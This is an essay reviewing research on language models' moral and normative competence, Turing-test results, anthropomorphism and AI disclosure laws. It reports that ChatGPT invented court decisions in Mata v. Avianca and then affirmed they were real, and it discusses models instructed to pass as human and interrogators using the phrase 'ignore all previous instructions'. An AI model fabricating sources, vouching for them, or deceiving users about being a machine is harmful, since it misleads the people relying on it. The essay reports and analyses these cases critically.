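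This is close to what Broersen means by a disconnect between knowledge and behaviour. People have similar lapses, as when someone who knows it is January writes last year's date on a form. The lapses in Hermes-4 show that a correct conclusion doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But the jump from 2% to 68% suggests that the disconnect is only partial and that the reasoning usually did affect the answer.

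Camassa and Shiller also had the models predict what they would do, and the predictions were right 83.5% of the time. Most models predicted that they would continue the pattern, and most usually did. Llama 3.3 70B made much the same prediction but hardly ever continued the pattern with fixed phrases, so it was right only 20.6% of the time. The other models may have scored well without self-knowledge, simply because the same prediction happened to match their behavior.

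The pressure in this experiment came from precedent, and no user argued for the other answer. A model that keeps its answer after 50 contrary examples might still change it when one user wrongly insists that 36 + 59 is 85, and the reverse is possible too.

### The facsimile problem

A model may give the right answers, even under pressure, by imitating moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the underlying distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. This closely resembles the distinction between conforming to a norm and responding to it.

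Haas and colleagues propose testing models with new questions, because a model may have seen the standard ones along with expert commentary on them. They also recommend questions that are hard to answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. They suggest asking each question in different words and formats, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

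Above all, researchers should change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes when it should. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but a surprise party can excuse it. Whether the lie comes on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The same method would work for the user who told a chatbot in confidence about her job application:

| Change to the story | Should the chatbot still keep the secret? |
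|---|---|
| Her manager asks on a Friday instead of a Monday | Yes |
| She wrote "just between us" instead of "keep this secret" | Yes |
| She now says the chatbot may speak freely | No |
| Her manager says the chatbot may speak freely | Yes |

A chatbot that had learned only to react to the words "keep this secret" would fail the second case, and one that obeyed whoever spoke last would fail the fourth. The simulated workplace chat described earlier was a similar test. It varied who tried to cancel a promise, and many models failed. If a model passed across a wide range of such changes, it would be hard to argue from its behaviour that it was a facsimile. Someone who still thought so would need a different reason, such as Fenoglio's claim that a chatbot has no position from which to make commitments.

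Most existing tests fall far short of this standard. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 66 used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have seen in training. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all of the 69 gave the model only the relevant facts, and just one made it find those facts in an unfiltered stream of events.

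*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this trimming helps, in two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The first used 12 moral dilemmas from earlier papers. Models and lay people had to identify what mattered in each dilemma, weigh it, explain why it mattered, reach a judgement and name any further information they would need. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

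For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and left the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did significantly worse than lay people at picking out the important facts. Two of them also did worse at weighing those facts. None differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

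The size of the change is easier to see as a probability. Kilov and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a score β such that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here σ is the function used in training reward models to turn a lead in score into a probability. The lay people's score is 0 by definition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 at picking out what mattered in the published dilemmas and −0.35 in the new stories, so the chance that judges would prefer its answer to the lay answer fell from about 53% to about 41%.

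Some features of the design make the comparison less clear. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers. GPT-4o, one of the models that didn't do significantly worse on the new stories, helped to rewrite them. The new stories were both unfamiliar and less neatly presented, so the experiment can't show which difference caused some models to do worse. Professional philosophers also did no better than lay people. Either they have no advantage with everyday dilemmas, or the judges couldn't recognise it, in which case the judges' votes are a doubtful measure of moral skill.

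MINT Lab's overview *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires. But the abstract values they endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Another study in the overview scored models' reasoning against criteria written by experts. The models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect if training had taught them which conclusions sound acceptable more thoroughly than how to reach them.

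Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe recent conclusions in this field as broadly pessimistic. But when researchers at RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a case, follow-up experiments suggested that much of the poor performance came from the required output format and the framing of the task.

The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more optimistic. It holds that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and suggests that doubters try their favourite dilemma on a capable model. The answers may well be impressive, but someone who types out a dilemma has already picked the facts that matter, and some of Kilov and colleagues' models fell behind at that step.

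### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

In all these experiments, the models had been told the rule or could have encountered the norm in training. A newcomer to an office or a village often has neither advantage and has to notice what people react to. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this ability normative competence in *Reading the Room*, and tested it with norms that no model could have known beforehand.

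Wynn and colleagues made up 48 norms for a small community of language models. One required a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, another required messages to begin with the invented word "gramblix", and another replaced "a" with "velmish". They call such norms "silly", meaning arbitrary and with no practical benefit of their own. Human societies also enforce plenty of silly norms, such as dress codes.

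The community had two established members, which knew the norm and always followed it, and one newcomer, which didn't know it. They worked through 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, discussing each for three rounds. The established members shared their answers and reasoning only if the newcomer's latest message followed the norm. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the questions went on. Seeing the others' reasoning made its own answers more accurate, so it had a good reason to learn the norm.

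A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions almost never learned the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough and that a model needs a separate component for inferring norms.

But they never mentioned a hidden rule to this newcomer. They told it to take part in debate and, if the others avoided discussion, to find constructive ways to restart it. A person given those instructions might reasonably apologise or ask what was wrong. The versions with an extra component were also told to imitate how the others wrote or to look for a rule, so they had a hint as well as the extra component. Wynn and colleagues could answer that nobody gives human newcomers such a hint, and that suspecting a rule is part of the skill. That seems right, but failing to suspect a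 rule is different from being unable to work one out.

The extra components used a second model to rewrite the newcomer's messages before it sent them. Wynn and colleagues tried four:

- Direct Edit rewrote each message to match transcripts of the community's discussions, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first wrote down what the rule seemed to be and then applied it.
- Contrastive compared messages that the community had accepted with messages that it had refused.
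- Theory of Mind kept notes on what each established member seemed to believe about the norm and how it enforced it.

Direct Edit did best, producing text that followed the norm about 61% of the time. The success rate of Infer + Edit depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. It was 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Norms that required a single symbol or fixed word were the easiest to follow. When a norm required a word to appear an exact number of times, models followed it in only 17% of cases, partly because they count poorly.

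Two of the norms differed only in the invented word that every message had to begin with. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the norm required that word. Someone who understood that every message must begin with a certain word wouldn't find one word so much harder than the other. Wynn and colleagues suspect that the models pick up whatever fits the templates they already write fluently, whether or not anyone enforces it.

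### Copying habits along with rules

To test this, Wynn and colleagues gave the established members habits unrelated to the norm, such as writing a star in their messages or repeatedly using the word "side". No member refused to answer a newcomer for lacking these habits. A newcomer that understood the community would have learned the norm and ignored the habits.

Instead, the better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it tended to copy the habits. The errors are visible in the rules that some components wrote down. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind component identified it, but its rule also required the star and the words "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive component's rule required "velmish" instead. Components that took refusals into account still copied the habits, though somewhat less than the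 others.

Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside. A guest who sees her hosts take off their shoes, touch the doorframe and hum may do all three just to be safe. To rule out this explanation, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the established members habits that took up much of that space, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet. The newcomer and the model that rewrote its messages both knew about the limit.

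Accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply for almost every component and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, lost more than half its performance on both measures. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits and had too few words left to give the answer or follow the norm.

That is the most likely explanation, and performance fell most in the versions that had copied most before. But it is an inference from the drop in performance, and the laborious habits may have caused trouble in other ways. A sonnet at the start of every message, for example, makes a single emoji harder to notice. Some other laborious habits, such as numbering at least twelve steps of reasoning, look like good ways to tackle an exam question, so a newcomer could have copied them to improve its answer.

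Children also copy pointless actions. According to research that Wynn and colleagues cite, they often do so because they think an adult's odd action is how the thing ought to be done. But in a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, preschool children copied unnecessary actions less when copying had a material cost. The models in *Reading the Room* were not selective in this way.

The comparison is suggestive at most, because no child or adult did the models' task. Many adults would struggle with it, since one norm required each message to contain the word "true" exactly twice, and a person could read a dozen of these messages without noticing. The children in these studies had also spent several years among adults who corrected them, whereas the newcomer had only 50 questions and a two-word refusal to learn from.

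The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, although larger models did some of the rewriting. The experiment used one newcomer, one unchanging set of community norms, and questions from a single exam set. Nearly all the norms concerned formatting or wording, and none had a point the newcomer could have grasped. This was deliberate, because a norm with an obvious point might already be in the training text, but it means the experiment tests whether a model can find out what a group enforces. A model could fail that test and still act on the point of a norm, for example by keeping a secret because somebody confided in it.

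The established members each had their own habits and were free to ignore the other's. A newcomer could therefore have learned that a star was optional by noticing that one of them left it out and still got answers, or by leaving it out itself and seeing what happened. Either way, it would have had to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Wynn and colleagues think future systems will need to make this kind of comparison to work out whether the community would have refused the same message without the habit.

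### Stating a rule and giving examples

Developers face this problem in practice when they decide whether to train a chatbot on a principle and the reasons for it, as Anthropic does with its constitution, or on examples of good behaviour. The experiments above give some idea of how a stated rule and a set of examples compare when they appear in a model's input.

A correct rule can help a lot, as it did when Abrams and colleagues listed the norms for GPT-4.1. A rule that the model has to infer is less reliable. In the community Wynn and colleagues studied, models did better on average by imitating the transcripts directly than by writing down a rule and applying it, because a mistake in the rule spoiled every message that followed. When Camassa and Shiller paired a correct rule with examples that contradicted it, models usually followed the examples.

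These results don't carry over directly to training, because none of the three comparisons changed a model's weights. A model that stops following a rule after 50 contrary examples in a conversation might follow it much more consistently if its developers had trained it on that rule. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one on texts explaining why confidences matter and the other on conversations in which a chatbot keeps secrets. They would then have to confide in both copies, using wording that wasn't in either one's training data.

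## Why fluent answers lead people to take chatbots for humans

Few users run tests like these. They judge a chatbot by its replies, much as they would judge a stranger on the telephone. When Ben asks Ana about the last train and she gives a relevant, polite answer, he assumes without reasoning it through that she understood the question, that she has some reason for what she says, and that he can complain to her if it is wrong. Until recently, all three were true of nearly everyone who could have given him such an answer.

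Training on human writing makes apt replies weaker evidence of a mind, and a standard formula shows by how much:

odds after the reply = odds before it × P(reply | understanding) / P(reply | no understanding)

An apt reply to an unusual question is strong evidence of understanding only if something without understanding would rarely give one. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone who understands the question replies aptly 90% of the time, and something that doesn't understand it does so 1% of the time. One apt reply then turns even odds of understanding into 90 to 1. If training on human writing raises the 1% to 80%, the same reply yields odds of only about 1.1 to 1. *The Embodied Hijack*, drawing on earlier experiments, reports that people still treat fluent output as evidence of understanding, even when a model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks suggests that it doesn't understand.

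Fluent answers can mislead people in three ways. A customer who writes to her bank's help page may believe that an employee is typing the replies. She may know that they come from a chatbot and still credit it with human understanding or feelings. Or she may give no thought to what produced the text and believe a false answer because it sounds right. Each mistake can happen without the others, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

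### Taking a machine for a person

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that matched a pattern in the user's sentence and put pieces of that sentence into a template. "You hate me" could become "What makes you think I hate you?" Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can turn questions back on people without seeming odd. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) recounts that people reacted to ELIZA in strikingly personal ways despite its simple rules. Researchers now call the habit of reading human qualities into simple programs the ELIZA effect. They also use ELIZA as a baseline. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA passed as human 22% of the time, slightly more often than the best version of GPT-3.5.

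Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could show its intelligence by passing for a person in a written conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026) followed his original design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games.

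Every language model had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human and some background information, such as recent news. Some also had instructions to write in the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
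|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't guessing, and both groups picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than the real people. The result for LLaMa among the students is less certain. They picked it in 45% of only 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%, so they may have had some ability to spot it.

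Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The longer conversations contained nearly three times as many messages but didn't help interrogators identify the person.

A machine can seem more human than a real person does. Jones and Bergen explain that an interrogator compares each conversation with her own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can match her idea of a person better than the real person does. A machine can also be told to use slang, while the human participants had no such instructions. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They based their verdicts on writing style (27%) and the flow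 of the conversation (23%) far more often than on intelligence. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences were least effective, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

Finnish ought to be harder for a model than English, because less of the training text is in Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland put questions of their own choosing to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers' measure is

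(correct − incorrect) / all verdicts = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

where 0 is what guessing would produce. They had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, and count the result as a pass. With so few judges, though, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.36, or about 68 right answers for every 32 wrong ones. The program also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one clue.

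People still detect machines more often in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk, and people classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time.

Passing a written test shows that a model can conform to the norms of casual chat, but not whether it responds to them, because the test records only whom the interrogator judged to be human. A model might write "gonna" because it has some grasp of how strangers put each other at ease, or because the word is likely after an instruction to use slang, and the verdict would be the same. An interrogator could test for the difference by changing one detail of a story at a time, but hardly anyone does this in five minutes of small talk.

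The need for a persona suggests that the models lacked something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that they can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish experiment weakens this explanation. Instead of writing a persona themselves, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It gave sensible advice, such as to hesitate now and then, to avoid lists and not to understand everything too quickly. So a newer model could state what ordinary chat requires, at least when asked. They didn't test whether it would have acted on this knowledge without first writing it out.

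They also think people who call the model's fluency surface mimicry underrate how much competence conversation takes, since outsiders normally need years in a community before they can pass as members. That is true of people, but the Finnish judges often relied on a cue that the model could easily supply, so its success was partly due to how they judged.

The norm of honesty works differently in a Turing test than in ordinary conversation. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", because a model has to claim to be human while the person only has to tell the truth. Lying in the game doesn't necessarily breach the norm, any more than bluffing does in poker. A system that responded to the norm would lie during the game and admit to being a machine outside it, but a Turing test covers only what the system says during the game.

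### Crediting a known machine with a mind

The user who asked a chatbot to keep her job application secret knew she was writing to a chatbot, but she may still have felt that somebody had listened and promised to keep the secret.

This reaction seems to be common. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. They told everyone it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 68% rated it humanlike, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious. Ratings of humanlikeness were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

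When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked the same people what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). These are mostly qualities that make a person easy to talk to. Response speed is poor evidence of a mind, but it is natural to feel that one is present because a person who is good to talk to has one.

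The gap between the two results also raises a doubt about the 75%. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that people can say something is conscious without believing it, and that surveys tend to treat such statements as beliefs. People say that a car hates cold mornings without having any theory about whether cars have feelings. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot is conscious may tick "somewhat conscious" because it paid attention to what she wrote. Her later behavior, such as hesitating to delete the conversation, would be better evidence of what she believes.

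Experiments that vary the chatbot give firmer evidence about causes. In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the chatbot. One had a human name, a human emoji, informal language, uneven response times and a warm manner that adapted to the user's, while another was plain and factual. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale. They did not rate it significantly higher for consciousness or intelligence, and it did not increase trust in every country. A name and a photograph may matter less than the writing. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs and found that humanlike writing had the most influence on how human the agent seemed. A design with a human name and photo but machine-like text seemed less human than one with humanlike text. Differences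 between the designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in these ratings, so most of it came from other sources, including the raters.

People rate a chatbot as more conscious when it appears to reflect on itself. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), self-reflection and expressions of emotion raised ratings most, and an emphasis on factual knowledge lowered them most. This looks inconsistent with the study in which a warmer chatbot seemed no more conscious. Perhaps the results differ because sympathising with a user's bad day is good manners, while "I'm not sure what I feel about this" appears to describe an inner life. Developers can train a model to write more or fewer sentences of either type. If this changes people's judgements of its consciousness while little else about the system changes, people are basing those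 judgements on the sentences.

Familiarity and expertise don't reliably keep people from attributing consciousness to chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives the example of a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it could discuss emotions and morality. The paper also cites a survey of Americans in which people who knew AI systems better attributed more consciousness to them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such relation with how often people used AI.

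A user's own needs may matter too. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) report that anxiety about close relationships made simulated users more likely to credit a chatbot with a mind, while the chatbot's social style made almost no difference. The users were language models playing characters, so the result shows how a model portrays an anxious person. It would need testing with real people before anyone relied on it.

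The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT understands questions. If they are right, a user who believes it understands her is correct, but she may believe it for poor reasons. If she relies on its warm tone and quick answers, she would have drawn the same conclusion about a system that answered the same way but understood nothing.

### Believing an answer because it sounds right

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and his side's brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had also confirmed that the decisions were real. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they kept standing by the decisions after the court questioned them.

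According to Sarma, the lawyers treated ChatGPT as something capable of testimony, as if it could check its evidence before asserting a claim. But one of them told the court he had taken it for a kind of super search engine. Although a search engine doesn't understand anything, it can only return documents that exist, and he relied on ChatGPT to do the same, so he could have made this mistake even if he were convinced that ChatGPT had no mind.

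Two habits that work well between people failed here. One is taking detail as a sign of truth. A person who invents a court decision has to make up the parties, the court, the date and the reasoning, and risks contradicting herself, so most people don't try. A language model can produce an invented citation with no more work than a real one. The other habit is asking "Are you sure?", which often makes a person admit that she was guessing, because she knows that she was. ChatGPT's second answer came from the same source as its first, so it was not an independent check, as looking up the cases in a legal database would have been.

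The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "hallucination" is the wrong word for chatbots' false statements. They prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it has the effect he wants. Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that a model designed to produce human-like text has no concern for truth, so even its true statements are bullshit. They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, and they are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces it.

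Their argument explains why the lawyer got a confident answer both times. The word "bullshit" fits ChatGPT because the chatbot's sentences have the form of claims that someone has checked. A lack of concern for truth isn't enough, since nobody calls a thermometer's readings bullshit even though it has no concern for truth either.

The main reply to this argument is that developers now train models for accuracy as well as plausibility. They reward answers that pass an automatic check, and many chatbots can search for a source before answering. If a model's answers change when the facts change, then in one sense they aren't indifferent to truth, whether or not the model cares about it. A defender of the argument can answer that this only makes the bullshit true more often, as when a salesman who will say anything happens to have a good product. That answer works if the accuracy is a by-product.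 It is less convincing if the training rewarded correct answers and not plausible wrong ones, because developers were then training the model specifically to be accurate.

Both sides can agree to test whether a model gives the true answer when the most plausible answer is false. A model trained to please raters will tend to give the plausible answer wherever the raters didn't know it was false, and in those cases the charge of bullshit still holds.

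People's trust in a chatbot's answers seems to depend little on whether they think the chatbot has feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people what mental states they thought a model had and let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions and consciousness, if anything followed it less. So persuading users that a chatbot feels nothing would probably not stop them from believing court cases it invented.

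### Telling people that it is a machine

Several laws now aim to keep people from mistaking chatbots for humans. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply at the start of August 2026, covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A narrower California law, in effect since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, a second California law has covered companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship. Their operators must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind users they know are minors at least every three hours in a continuing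 conversation.

A notice that a chatbot is a machine corrects the belief that a human is typing, provided people see the notice and believe it. It has much less effect on the belief that the machine has a human mind. In the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of participants rated GPT-4o conscious, although all of them had received such a notice a few minutes earlier. The study had no comparison group without a notice, so the notice may have lowered the figure, but 75% is still high. *The Embodied Hijack* likewise cites work in which people kept attributing minds to systems after learning that they were artificial, and a review of studies in which users ascribed beliefs and goals to systems that, by their own account, had none.

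A notice can do more if it states the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,500 people in the United Kingdom in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 applied. The chatbot tried to change their minds on issues where earlier research had found AI persuasion to be strong. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" label modelled on the European Union's design. The study found that disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade made it less persuasive. We would expect this from human conversation, since listeners discount a friend's praise of a restaurant once they learn that she owns it. Knowing that the speaker is a machine gives them no particular reason to discount its claims, especially if they think machines are accurate.

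### Denying an ability because the speaker is a machine

People also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a system can't do something because it is a machine. In the Finnish experiment, judges mentioned colloquial language in 23 of their assessments and always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, undecided six times and wrong fifteen times. They knew their own language well but underrated the model. A low opinion of chatbots can therefore lead people to take them for humans, because someone who thinks that no machine can write slang will take any machine that does for a person.

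Some of ELIZA's successes had the same cause. Interrogators picked it as the human because it was sarcastic, or because, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude". They expected AI to be helpful and polite, and the sixty-year-old program didn't fit that expectation. Such ideas also led interrogators to misjudge the real people in these games, since each time an interrogator chose GPT-4.5 as the human, she also judged a real person to be a machine.

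Outside the laboratory, the mistake usually takes the form of an argument. Suppose a user insists that 36 + 59 is 85, and a chatbot explains his arithmetic error. He replies that a text predictor can't know arithmetic and keeps his answer. He is right that the chatbot's fluency proves little, but its explanation is correct, and he could check it in a few seconds. Similarly, if a chatbot objects to a request to break a confidence, whether the objection is sound doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

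Researchers could measure this bias by showing people the same conversation, telling half of them that a person wrote the replies and half that a chatbot did. Since the words would be the same, any difference in how well the two groups think the writer understood the question would come from what they were told about the writer. To tell whether people give the chatbot too much credit or too little, the researchers would also need an independent measure of what it can do, such as the tests Haas and colleagues recommend, which change one fact at a time.
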